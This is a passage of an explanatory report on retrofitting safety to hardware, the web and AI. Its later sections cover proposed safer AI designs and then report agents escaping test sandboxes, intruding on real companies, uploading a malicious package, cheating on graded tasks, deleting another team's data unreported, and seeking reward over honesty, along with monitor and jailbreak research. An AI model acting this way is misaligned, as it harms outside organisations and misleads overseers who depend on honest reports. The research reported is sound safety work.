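The first figure comes from *Initial results*, a page from the same project, and the others come from Watson and colleagues. Only the first describes standard protection on the chip that Arm made. To get the last figure, the researchers ran ordinary code with pointers twice the usual size, assuming that engineers can remove nearly every other source of slowdown. They had good reasons to assume this, having already traced much of the slowdown to particular faults in a rushed design. But they include CHERI's inventors, and nobody has yet built a chip with these improvements.

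Real software can do worse than these averages. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, adapted six database systems and measured slowdowns of 20% to 60% with CHERI on Morello, compared with about 10% with MTE on a commercial server. Databases follow many pointers, and CHERI doubles the size of each one, so half as many fit in the processor's fast memory. CHERI also took considerably more work to adopt than MTE.

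To stop use-after-free bugs, the system also has to find old capabilities and cancel them. In tests on a prototype, *CHERI-D* (2026) reports an average overhead of 13.3% for an existing method and 1.6% for a new one. The new method so far handles only small blocks of memory. By the 10% rule from 2013, Morello is too slow for most users, but a well-designed successor might be fast enough.

### Who moves first?

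CHERI needs new chips as well as recompiled software, and each is of little use without the other. Microsoft (2022) wrote that few developers want to adapt their code for a processor that nobody sells, and that "no one wants to ship an ISA with no software" (an ISA is the set of instructions a processor understands). Hooker described the same problem in AI research.

The British government tried to break the deadlock by paying for a prototype and for software to run on it. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the total at over £80 million of public money and £200 million from industry. The Department then offered up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips and set up a programme to find the first customers.

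An earlier study for the Department, DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), assessed CHERI's chances in five sectors:

| Sector | Prospects | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded and connected devices | Best | Simple, cheap chips, often with little old code |
| Defence | Promising | The government is the buyer and can ask for it |
| Telecoms networks | Mixed | Lower maintenance costs, but expensive equipment that companies replace slowly |
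| Cars | Mixed | A strong need for security, but complex supply chains and regulations |
| Phones and tablets | Low for now | Chip space goes to features that customers ask for, and there is a great deal of software to update |

The ranking fits the theory of lock-in well, because the products with the best prospects are those with the least to carry over. It is still a forecast, based largely on interviews and surveys.

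CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) reports that most adoption is still at the stage of evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. The main barriers it lists are few production chips, fragmented tools, a shortage of skills, gaps in certification, unfinished standards and limited commercial demand. The Alliance exists to promote CHERI, so its admission that demand is weak is credible. Software has advanced faster than hardware, which suggests that public money solved the software half of the problem first.

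*CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes four projects due to start in April 2026, including a device that protects high-security workstations and a controller for electricity networks. Ravishankar, who works for the consultancy that runs the programme, reports that adoption is fastest when a buyer is about to replace equipment anyway, which is when switching costs least.

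MTE offers weaker protection than CHERI but reached phones first. It leaves pointers the same size, and most programs need few changes. Apple also controls its own chips, operating system and allocators, so it could introduce the hardware and software support together.

### Encrypted web traffic

When the web began, anyone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could read or change the pages. In the mid-1990s Netscape, a browser maker, added an encrypted channel called SSL, which later became TLS. Web pages travel through it in their usual format, so site owners didn't need to redesign their sites. The site proves its identity with a certificate, a statement signed by an organisation the browser trusts.

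For twenty years, mainly shops, banks and login pages used HTTPS. The certificates it requires usually cost money, and administrators had to install and renew them by hand. The non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public in late 2015, with software that renews them automatically. Chrome started labelling unencrypted login pages "not secure" in 2017 and extended the warning to all unencrypted pages in 2018. The encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox rose from around 40% in 2015 to over 80% by 2020.

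Nobody can say how much each change contributed. Disclosures about government surveillance had made encryption a public issue in 2013, and Google had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014. But if the earlier explanations are right, the free certificates and the warnings should both have helped, because the certificates reduced the cost of switching and the warnings showed visitors a lack of safety they couldn't see before.

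Nearly every browser also supported encryption already, so a website could protect its visitors as soon as it installed a certificate, without waiting for others to act.

HTTPS, which added encryption to web connections, gave strong protection only when sites stopped allowing unencrypted ones. While a site still accepted unencrypted connections, an attacker on the network could keep a visitor's browser from switching to the encrypted version. Sites can now tell browsers to use only encrypted connections in future. The encryption software can also have bugs of its own. In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw, a missing bounds check in the C library OpenSSL, was found to let attackers read passwords and keys from servers' memory. HTTPS also doesn't protect visitors from dishonest sites, which can get certificates as easily as honest ones.

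### Secure routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to each other the addresses they can reach. The original design has no way to check these announcements. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route for some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread abroad, and routers used the false route instead of YouTube's own because it covered a smaller block of addresses. Much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

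Network operators have since added a partial fix. The holder of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can check announcements against the record and reject those that conflict. By 2024 more than half of the internet's routes had such records. The check would stop a mistake like Pakistan Telecom's wherever networks use it, but an attacker can still invent a path that appears to end at the authorized network.

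BGPsec, a standard published in 2017, would prevent this by having each network along a path sign the announcement. Hardly any network uses it, because the protection breaks at the first one that doesn't take part. Suppose a route crosses four networks and adopters are scattered at random:

| Networks that have adopted | Routes protected from end to end |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |

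Real adopters could do better by starting with networks that exchange a lot of traffic directly. But each early adopter pays for new equipment and gets very little in return, whereas a website benefits from encryption immediately. There is also no company with as much influence over networks as browser makers have over websites.

Insecure routing can undermine even strong encryption. Before issuing a certificate for a website, the issuer usually contacts the site over the internet to check that the applicant controls it. An attacker who diverts that traffic may obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site. Issuers now repeat the check from several places, which makes this attack harder.

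### When a retrofit can be strong

A retrofit can be almost as safe as a design that was safe from the start if every action that could cause the failure has to pass a check. CHERI checks each use of a pointer, and TLS protects everything sent between browser and site. Stack canaries and control-flow integrity check only for particular steps in an attack, so attackers look for other ways to reach the same goal.

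The check must also hold against an attacker who knows how it works and can read the program's memory. Randomised memory layouts fail this test, and memory tagging passes only while the tags stay secret. TLS also depends on secret keys, but they are too long to guess, and a site can keep them out of the program that handles its pages. Finally, the unprotected route has to be closed. Browsers did this when they began refusing unencrypted connections to sites that asked them to.

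Whether people adopt a retrofit depends on whether it causes little slowdown, keeps old software working, and either benefits the first adopter or has the backing of a company powerful enough to make it the default. Randomised memory layouts became widespread because they did well on these criteria, despite being technically weak. CHERI is technically strong but does poorly on them.

Defences that only make attacks more expensive are still worth having. Apple says that the spyware it wants to stop costs millions of dollars to develop and is aimed at very few people, so raising that cost should spare some of those people. But this kind of protection depends on skilled attackers being scarce and slow, and Calif's exploit took less than a week. Faster bug finding weakens a check that covers every access much less, because the check already stops most of the bugs found.

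## What has become of the proposed safer alternatives to today's AI?

A retrofit such as encryption works because engineers can say exactly what it must prevent. Nobody can do that for most of what a large neural network produces, so some researchers want to build AI differently rather than add protection afterwards. The two most developed proposals are Guaranteed Safe AI, which would check a powerful system's actions against a mathematical model of the world before allowing them, and Scientist AI, which would make predictions but have no goals. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, helped write the paper that defined the first approach and leads the work on the second.

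### A gatekeeper for the power grid

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts around the AI. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether an action meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure. The AI itself can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, because its output has no effect until the verifier approves it.

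An electricity grid makes a good example because supply must match demand from moment to moment. Here is an invented world model for the next five minutes on a small grid:

- Demand will be between 900 and 1,000 megawatts.
- Wind farms will supply between 250 and 350 megawatts.
- At most one gas generator will fail, and each supplies up to 100 megawatts.

The specification is that supply must never fall more than 20 megawatts short of demand. Too much power isn't a problem here, because the operator can switch off wind turbines.

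Suppose the AI proposes 800 megawatts of gas power. The verifier looks for the worst case the model allows, which is the highest demand, the least wind and one failed generator. Supply is then 250 + 700 = 950 megawatts, 50 short of demand, so the verifier rejects the plan and reports the case in which it failed. The AI then proposes 830 megawatts. This reduces the worst shortfall to 20 megawatts, which the verifier accepts, and the plan goes ahead.

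The world model only has to give a range that contains the true demand, not an exact prediction. A wider range is more likely to be right, but planning for it costs more. For example, if demand might reach 1,050 megawatts, the grid needs 880 megawatts of gas.

A real grid is much harder to verify because its frequency and voltage change continuously and some of its controllers may be neural networks. One method is to look for a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. The controller is safe if its actions always lower that number, moving the grid towards a stable state. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI can search for it and a small trusted program can check it.

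Even a correct proof doesn't guarantee safety if the world model is wrong. If two generators fail at once in the invented grid, supply falls 120 megawatts short. A similar failure occurred in Britain on 9 August 2019, though no AI was involved. The grid operator held about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, enough to replace the largest single source. After a lightning strike, a wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators disconnected in quick succession. The total loss was nearly twice the reserve, and more than a million customers lost power.

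Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With five-minute steps and an ε of one in 100,000, the guarantee is 99.7% for a day but only 35% for a year. They therefore suggest approving plans for short periods and adding a monitor that compares the model with what is happening. If the two disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over.

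### Models of the world and definitions of harm

Engineers who use formal methods have objected that nobody has adequate models of the physical world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, use proofs for parts of their software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Living things are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that synthesizes genetic sequences only after screening out any that could help produce a pathogen. Critics answer that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

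Supporters reply that the model can be conservative instead of exact. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to show that it can't infect people. This requires checking pairs of proteins instead of a whole body, though the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The reply is good but incomplete. A sequence can also do harm by coding for a poison, and nobody can yet predict how proteins interact with anything close to the certainty of a proof.

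Critics also point out that harm has no formal definition. For an electricity grid, a figure such as 20 megawatts is enough to define it, but whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute tends to stop working once a capable system optimises for it. Supporters have since said that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended to specify.

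Dalrymple and colleagues defend the world model by arguing that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't read and a verifier can't use. Their more convincing argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down where others can dispute them.

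Guarantees are most needed for very general systems, but the workable examples are closed tasks such as running a power grid. A proof can protect the grid, but it doesn't cover the same AI when its owner also sells it as a chatbot. To close this gap, governments would have to require gatekeepers, or companies would have to agree on them.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan by the programme's first director, is subtitled "Constructing safety by design". The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

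One part of the programme would build the tools for writing models and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit to train AI systems to use them. Other teams would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and similar problems.

ARIA paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million training project, but dropped it in November 2025 and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon gain many of the necessary abilities by default, and that he would probably have chosen none of the teams. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, he quickly agreed that they should.

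ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for applications in energy and other physical systems. The original plan had relied on the possibility that the riskiest AI would not become openly available, so that a gatekeeper could offer a safer way to use it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page of programme updates, rapid progress proved that assumption wrong. Projects already under way continued. In one, a start-up interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

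Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026. The new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". Today's AI had improved faster than the programme's alternative could, and the alternative lacked the demand that a rule might have created. The Orange Book's backers had similarly counted on government buyers to create demand.

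### What ARIA builds now

The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now focuses on open-source tools that let many AI agents produce verified work together. Ammann wants a common language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks, because existing languages usually handle only some of these. A new kind of database would accept a theorem only if it comes with a proof. Each agent would work on its own copy of the database, so thousands of attempts could run at once.

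People would spend their time on the specifications, and other tools would help them by finding surprising cases and hidden assumptions. ARIA also funds work on who should decide which risks are acceptable.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where most of what has to be modelled is software. In May 2026, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified security software and for one independent team to attack it. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review. Possible targets include software that protects critical infrastructure networks and software that runs AI models.

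Even perfect proofs would not prevent most losses from cyberattacks. ARIA cites an estimate that only 30–40% of those losses come from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers. The first projects were due to start in September 2026. According to *Safeguarded AI*, an undated ARIA programme page, ARIA will announce the successful teams "in the coming months" and is still accepting proposals from others.

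The programme relies more on deep learning than it did at the start. Ordinary language models will write both the software and the proofs, which is practical now that proofs take much less work to produce. A proof checker will reject any invalid proofs, but Ammann still lists as an open question whether leading models will remain steerable through 2030.

Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models with the new tools, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. If they do, they will have adopted part of the alternative to their own design. Software written by AI would be safer, but the AI's own actions would still not have to be proven safe.

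### Someone said it, or it is true

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI a few months before Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in June 2025. *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* (Nolan, 2025) reported his concern at the time of the launch about deception and self-preservation in existing systems. Bengio thinks both stages of ordinary training can create hidden goals. A model may pick up human drives when it learns to imitate people, and it may learn to flatter or deceive people when developers reward it for pleasing them.

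The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training it, developers label most text as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. They label only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts.

Suppose three local websites post that a bridge is closed, while a sensor on the bridge records normal traffic. An ordinary language model that learns from the posts becomes more likely to write that the bridge is closed. The predictor has to explain the posts and the sensor reading together. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

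| | If the bridge is closed | If it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any evidence | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of the three posts | 90% | 5% |
| Chance of the sensor reading | 1% | 95% |
| All three multiplied | 0.09% | 4.3% |

The 5% allows for the possibility that the websites copied the same outdated notice. The posts alone would make a closure 67% likely, but the sensor reading lowers that to 2%. Statisticians call this result the Bayesian posterior. No computer can calculate it exactly for every question people might ask, so LawZero wants to train a neural network to approximate it.

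A second network, the explainer, generates possible reasons for the evidence, such as "the websites copied an old notice", and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Whenever the data include "someone said X", the possible explanations must include "X is true". This gives the system practice at judging facts even in history or psychology, where the data are mostly what people have said. Bengio and his colleagues assume, but have not shown, that this practice will carry over well enough.

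### No reward for what happens next

The other main change concerns what developers reward. If an AI forecast a 90% chance that a bank would fail, and the bank's customers read the forecast, they could panic and cause the failure. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, training might favour forecasts that cause the outcomes they predict.

LawZero would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that happened because of its answers. Later events could be used as data for a new predictor. If forecasts of 5% and 90% would each prove accurate once published, separate code that people can inspect would choose between them, for example by taking the safer one.

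This rule also forbids developers from choosing between two versions of the predictor based on which forecasts better after release. Companies routinely compare products this way, so a commercial developer would have to give up a useful practice.

LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the action, and the system would block the action if it raised that chance too much. The guardrail needs no change to the agent, so it is a retrofit.

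The later plan is to build an agent from the predictor itself, which would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely. Bengio acknowledges in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a clever agent might find actions the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. He wants the predictor to also estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the system can reject an action when the answer is unreliable. That helps only if the predictor can detect which of its answers are unreliable.

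### The safety case of July 2026

In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if, even with a guardrail, using it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Their main result is short:

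```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C
```

A predictor's error is how far its answers are from the ideal ones. If all the predictors that training might start from are grouped by error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any one group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

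They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, and its guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it does assume independence, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. If a single gap in how the predictor models slow manipulation caused all 10,000 errors, the chance would be closer to 1%.

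They also expect C to be small, because training never rewards the predictor for causing anything and so would move towards the dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of error, but failing to find them would prove little. As with the proof of the midpoint function, the mathematics can be right even if the actual predictor behaves differently.

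The argument also requires informative data that nobody has rigged, and an ideal predictor that is itself safe to use with the guardrail. The process for separating facts from claims is so far only a list of requirements. People must also choose which harms to prevent, a problem that Guaranteed Safe AI shares. Bengio and colleagues reply that their definition of harm can be imperfect because training gives the predictor no incentive to exploit flaws in the definition. That defence is weaker when the guardrail screens someone else's agent, which may have been trained to get results by whatever means work.

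They also discuss the problem of a network not reporting something it has learned. The explainer helps by putting the reasons for a prediction into words, and false reasons should make the probabilities inconsistent. But they call this only a partial solution, because some of what the network has learned may be impossible to put into words. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, expresses the hope that the system won't lie, even if it doesn't report everything it has learned.

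LawZero's safety case covers a single predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes, and agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero plans to build next. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), by LawZero, claims that accuracy and safety don't trade off. That can't be true of misuse, since an accurate and honest predictor would also help someone plan an attack.

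### Little evidence from experiments so far

Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test their assumptions but leave the tests to future work. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a passage, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

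Given some examples, the models also learned to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers have used one of them, dropout, during training, so a model might be able to notice when it is being trained. The result adds to the worry that models could behave differently when developers are watching, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

A useful first test would be to train a small predictor and an ordinary language model on the same data, then compare how often each gives a confident wrong answer when most sources are wrong. This would show whether separating facts from claims works, but not whether a much larger predictor would be free of hidden goals.

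### How much of deep learning Scientist AI keeps

Bengio says that Scientist AI can use the same raw data as today's models and many of the same tools, including neural networks and the usual method of adjusting them. It differs in how the data is labelled and in the training objective. Because it keeps most of the existing technology, it should be far easier to adopt than a design that needs new chips.

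But the predictor can't safely reuse the most expensive part of today's AI, the trained model. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor does not start from an existing language model, though they suggest that researchers could start from one in experiments to test whether the new objective improves safety and reasoning. A product built this way would cost much less, but it might inherit the human drives that LawZero wants to avoid. Designers of capability systems faced the same choice when they supported Unix programs, and the more existing software they reused, the more of its weaknesses they kept.

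Critics doubt that LawZero can keep up with leading models, which improve quickly and are expensive to match. Even a guardrail would need to keep up, because it has to understand an agent's plans well enough to judge them. LawZero's researchers thank charities and public bodies for their support, including the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures and ARIA. A leading AI company could more easily afford to train a large Scientist AI, but it would need a reason to spend that money on an unproven method.

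### Other proposed replacements

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that machines should be uncertain about what people want. In his approach, a person and a machine play a game in which both are rewarded for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. Suppose a robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to its owner. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first is worth 5, because the owner will allow the action only if it is good.

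The robot therefore has a reason to let people stop it, at least until it becomes sure of their preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several sets of preferences, so the robot could become sure of the wrong ones. AI companies train their models on human feedback, but they haven't adopted this design for their main products.

Researchers in agent foundations study idealised decision-makers, for example to find out when a machine would accept correction, and hope to derive a safe design from what they learn. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did most to establish the field, shifted its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024, and its agent-foundations team left. Some researchers have continued independently, but the work has not yet produced a system that could compete with a language model.

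Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, dominated the field before neural networks did. People can read its rules but have to write them by hand. The Cyc project began entering common-sense knowledge this way in 1984 and never came close to the range of a modern chatbot. Some researchers now hope to extract readable programs from neural networks instead. In 2024 they did this for very small networks that had learned simple tasks such as adding binary numbers.

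Neurosymbolic systems, which combine learning with explicit logic, have done much better. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, with a second system for geometry, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In AlphaProof, a neural network suggested the proof steps and Lean checked them. The AI-written software proofs described earlier work the same way, so this part of symbolic AI is thriving as a checker for deep learning's output.

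## How well does safety added to deep learning hold?

AI companies have gone ahead without these alternatives. They train a network to predict text, then train it further to behave well, and add other systems that monitor for problems. Most of those systems are also neural networks, so nobody can read their rules either.

### Training on approval

A network fresh from its first training simply continues text. If someone asks it how to treat a burn, it may reply with three more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. Developers change this with feedback. The network writes two answers, a person picks the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict such choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer the first answer is:

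```
1 / (1 + e^(score of second − score of first))
```

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between the two. Developers then adjust the main network to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward.

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so companies also have AI systems compare answers, often against written principles. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one of them, which says that Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

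Written principles let outsiders see and criticise what a developer is aiming for. But training a network on them changes the same billions of numbers as any other training, rather than adding rules that run like lines of code. This makes bad answers rarer but doesn't rule any out.

Adding safety to a deep learning model can also improve one behaviour and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. By contrast, adding a bounds check to one function seldom makes another function less safe.

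### Classifiers, readouts and monitors

Other layers check the network's inputs and outputs without changing the network. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, although Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious. Approved organisations can use the same network, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some classifiers switched off.

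Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the classifiers on nearly any request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it wants them to require enough time and resources that they can be caught before anyone uses them widely. Hardening C programs has the same aim.

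Researchers can also record a network's internal activity, work out which patterns go with which ideas, and check whether a worrying pattern is active while the model works. In the version of this check that cheema describes, a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 1 means no sign of the pattern and 6 or more means the pattern is connected to a specific choice the model made. The method can find only patterns that researchers have learned to recognise, so a clean result doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

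Monitoring is the last layer. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. A second model can monitor an agent by reading its actions and written reasoning, then block an action or call in a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of these techniques are new and that nobody knows their limits well. They also depend on the agent's written reasoning including what determined its actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring work and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

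### Falling rates, and a wide spread

Measured misbehaviour can drop quickly. In one test, Anthropic weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released five months later, in 3.1%. The rate for Opus 5.5, released in September, was 3.3%, so the improvement wasn't limited to one model.

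A developer that runs its own tests can train its models, even unintentionally, to do well on them. Gray Swan, a security startup, keeps its test items private for this reason. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it.

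| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). They show that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, but some haven't done so. Two of Google's models differ by nearly 55 percentage points.

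Even the best rate adds up over many tasks. If an agent cheated independently on 0.8% of its tasks, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be 55%. Real work may involve fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, but companies give agents far more than 100 tasks.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with the strictest warning, which listed forbidden actions and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more after a warning, but that could be chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

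Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Studies that count cheating automatically may undercount it. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA reports that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

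Anthropic then searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Claude was taking tests built by an outside partner and had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

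The cases were hard to find. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including one from January in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had done the same kind of thing. Nobody had noticed that intrusion for at least six months, although it was recorded in the company's own files. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

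UK AISI, by contrast, had given the models internet access on purpose. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents built on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online.

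Both sets of Anthropic incidents involved models running without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in the public versions, so they provide little evidence about how well classifiers work, but some about safety training, which was still in place. In June Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions) was low in an automated assessment. That may well have been true of the situations the assessment covered, but the rate of 9 in 43 in a situation it didn't cover shows that one sample of behaviour can be a poor guide to another.

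Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, draws a similar conclusion, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributing the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Why do agents misbehave?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a conclusion that lets it continue, for example that a real company's server must be part of the simulation. The other is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults.

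Bengio thinks the causes lie in how models are trained. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) repeats his warning that models pick up human goals from the text they imitate. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train models to reach correct answers through written reasoning, to complete tasks with tools, and to win the approval of human raters or of AI systems that imitate those raters. After training, the system behaves as if it would still be rewarded.

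This could lead to self-preservation as well as flattery. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system that searches well for ways to reach its goals may pursue both without being asked. Agents with overlapping goals also have a reason to work together. More capable systems search better, so Bengio expects this behaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

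An experiment published two months earlier supports the part about rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do what their developers want or what the grader, the automatic process that scores them, rewards. The two usually coincide, so observing behaviour alone can't show which one a model has learned. The researchers separated them by changing what the models believed.

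They took an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from the same run of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

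| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when "the grader rewards finishing" | Broke it when "the grader rewards honesty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

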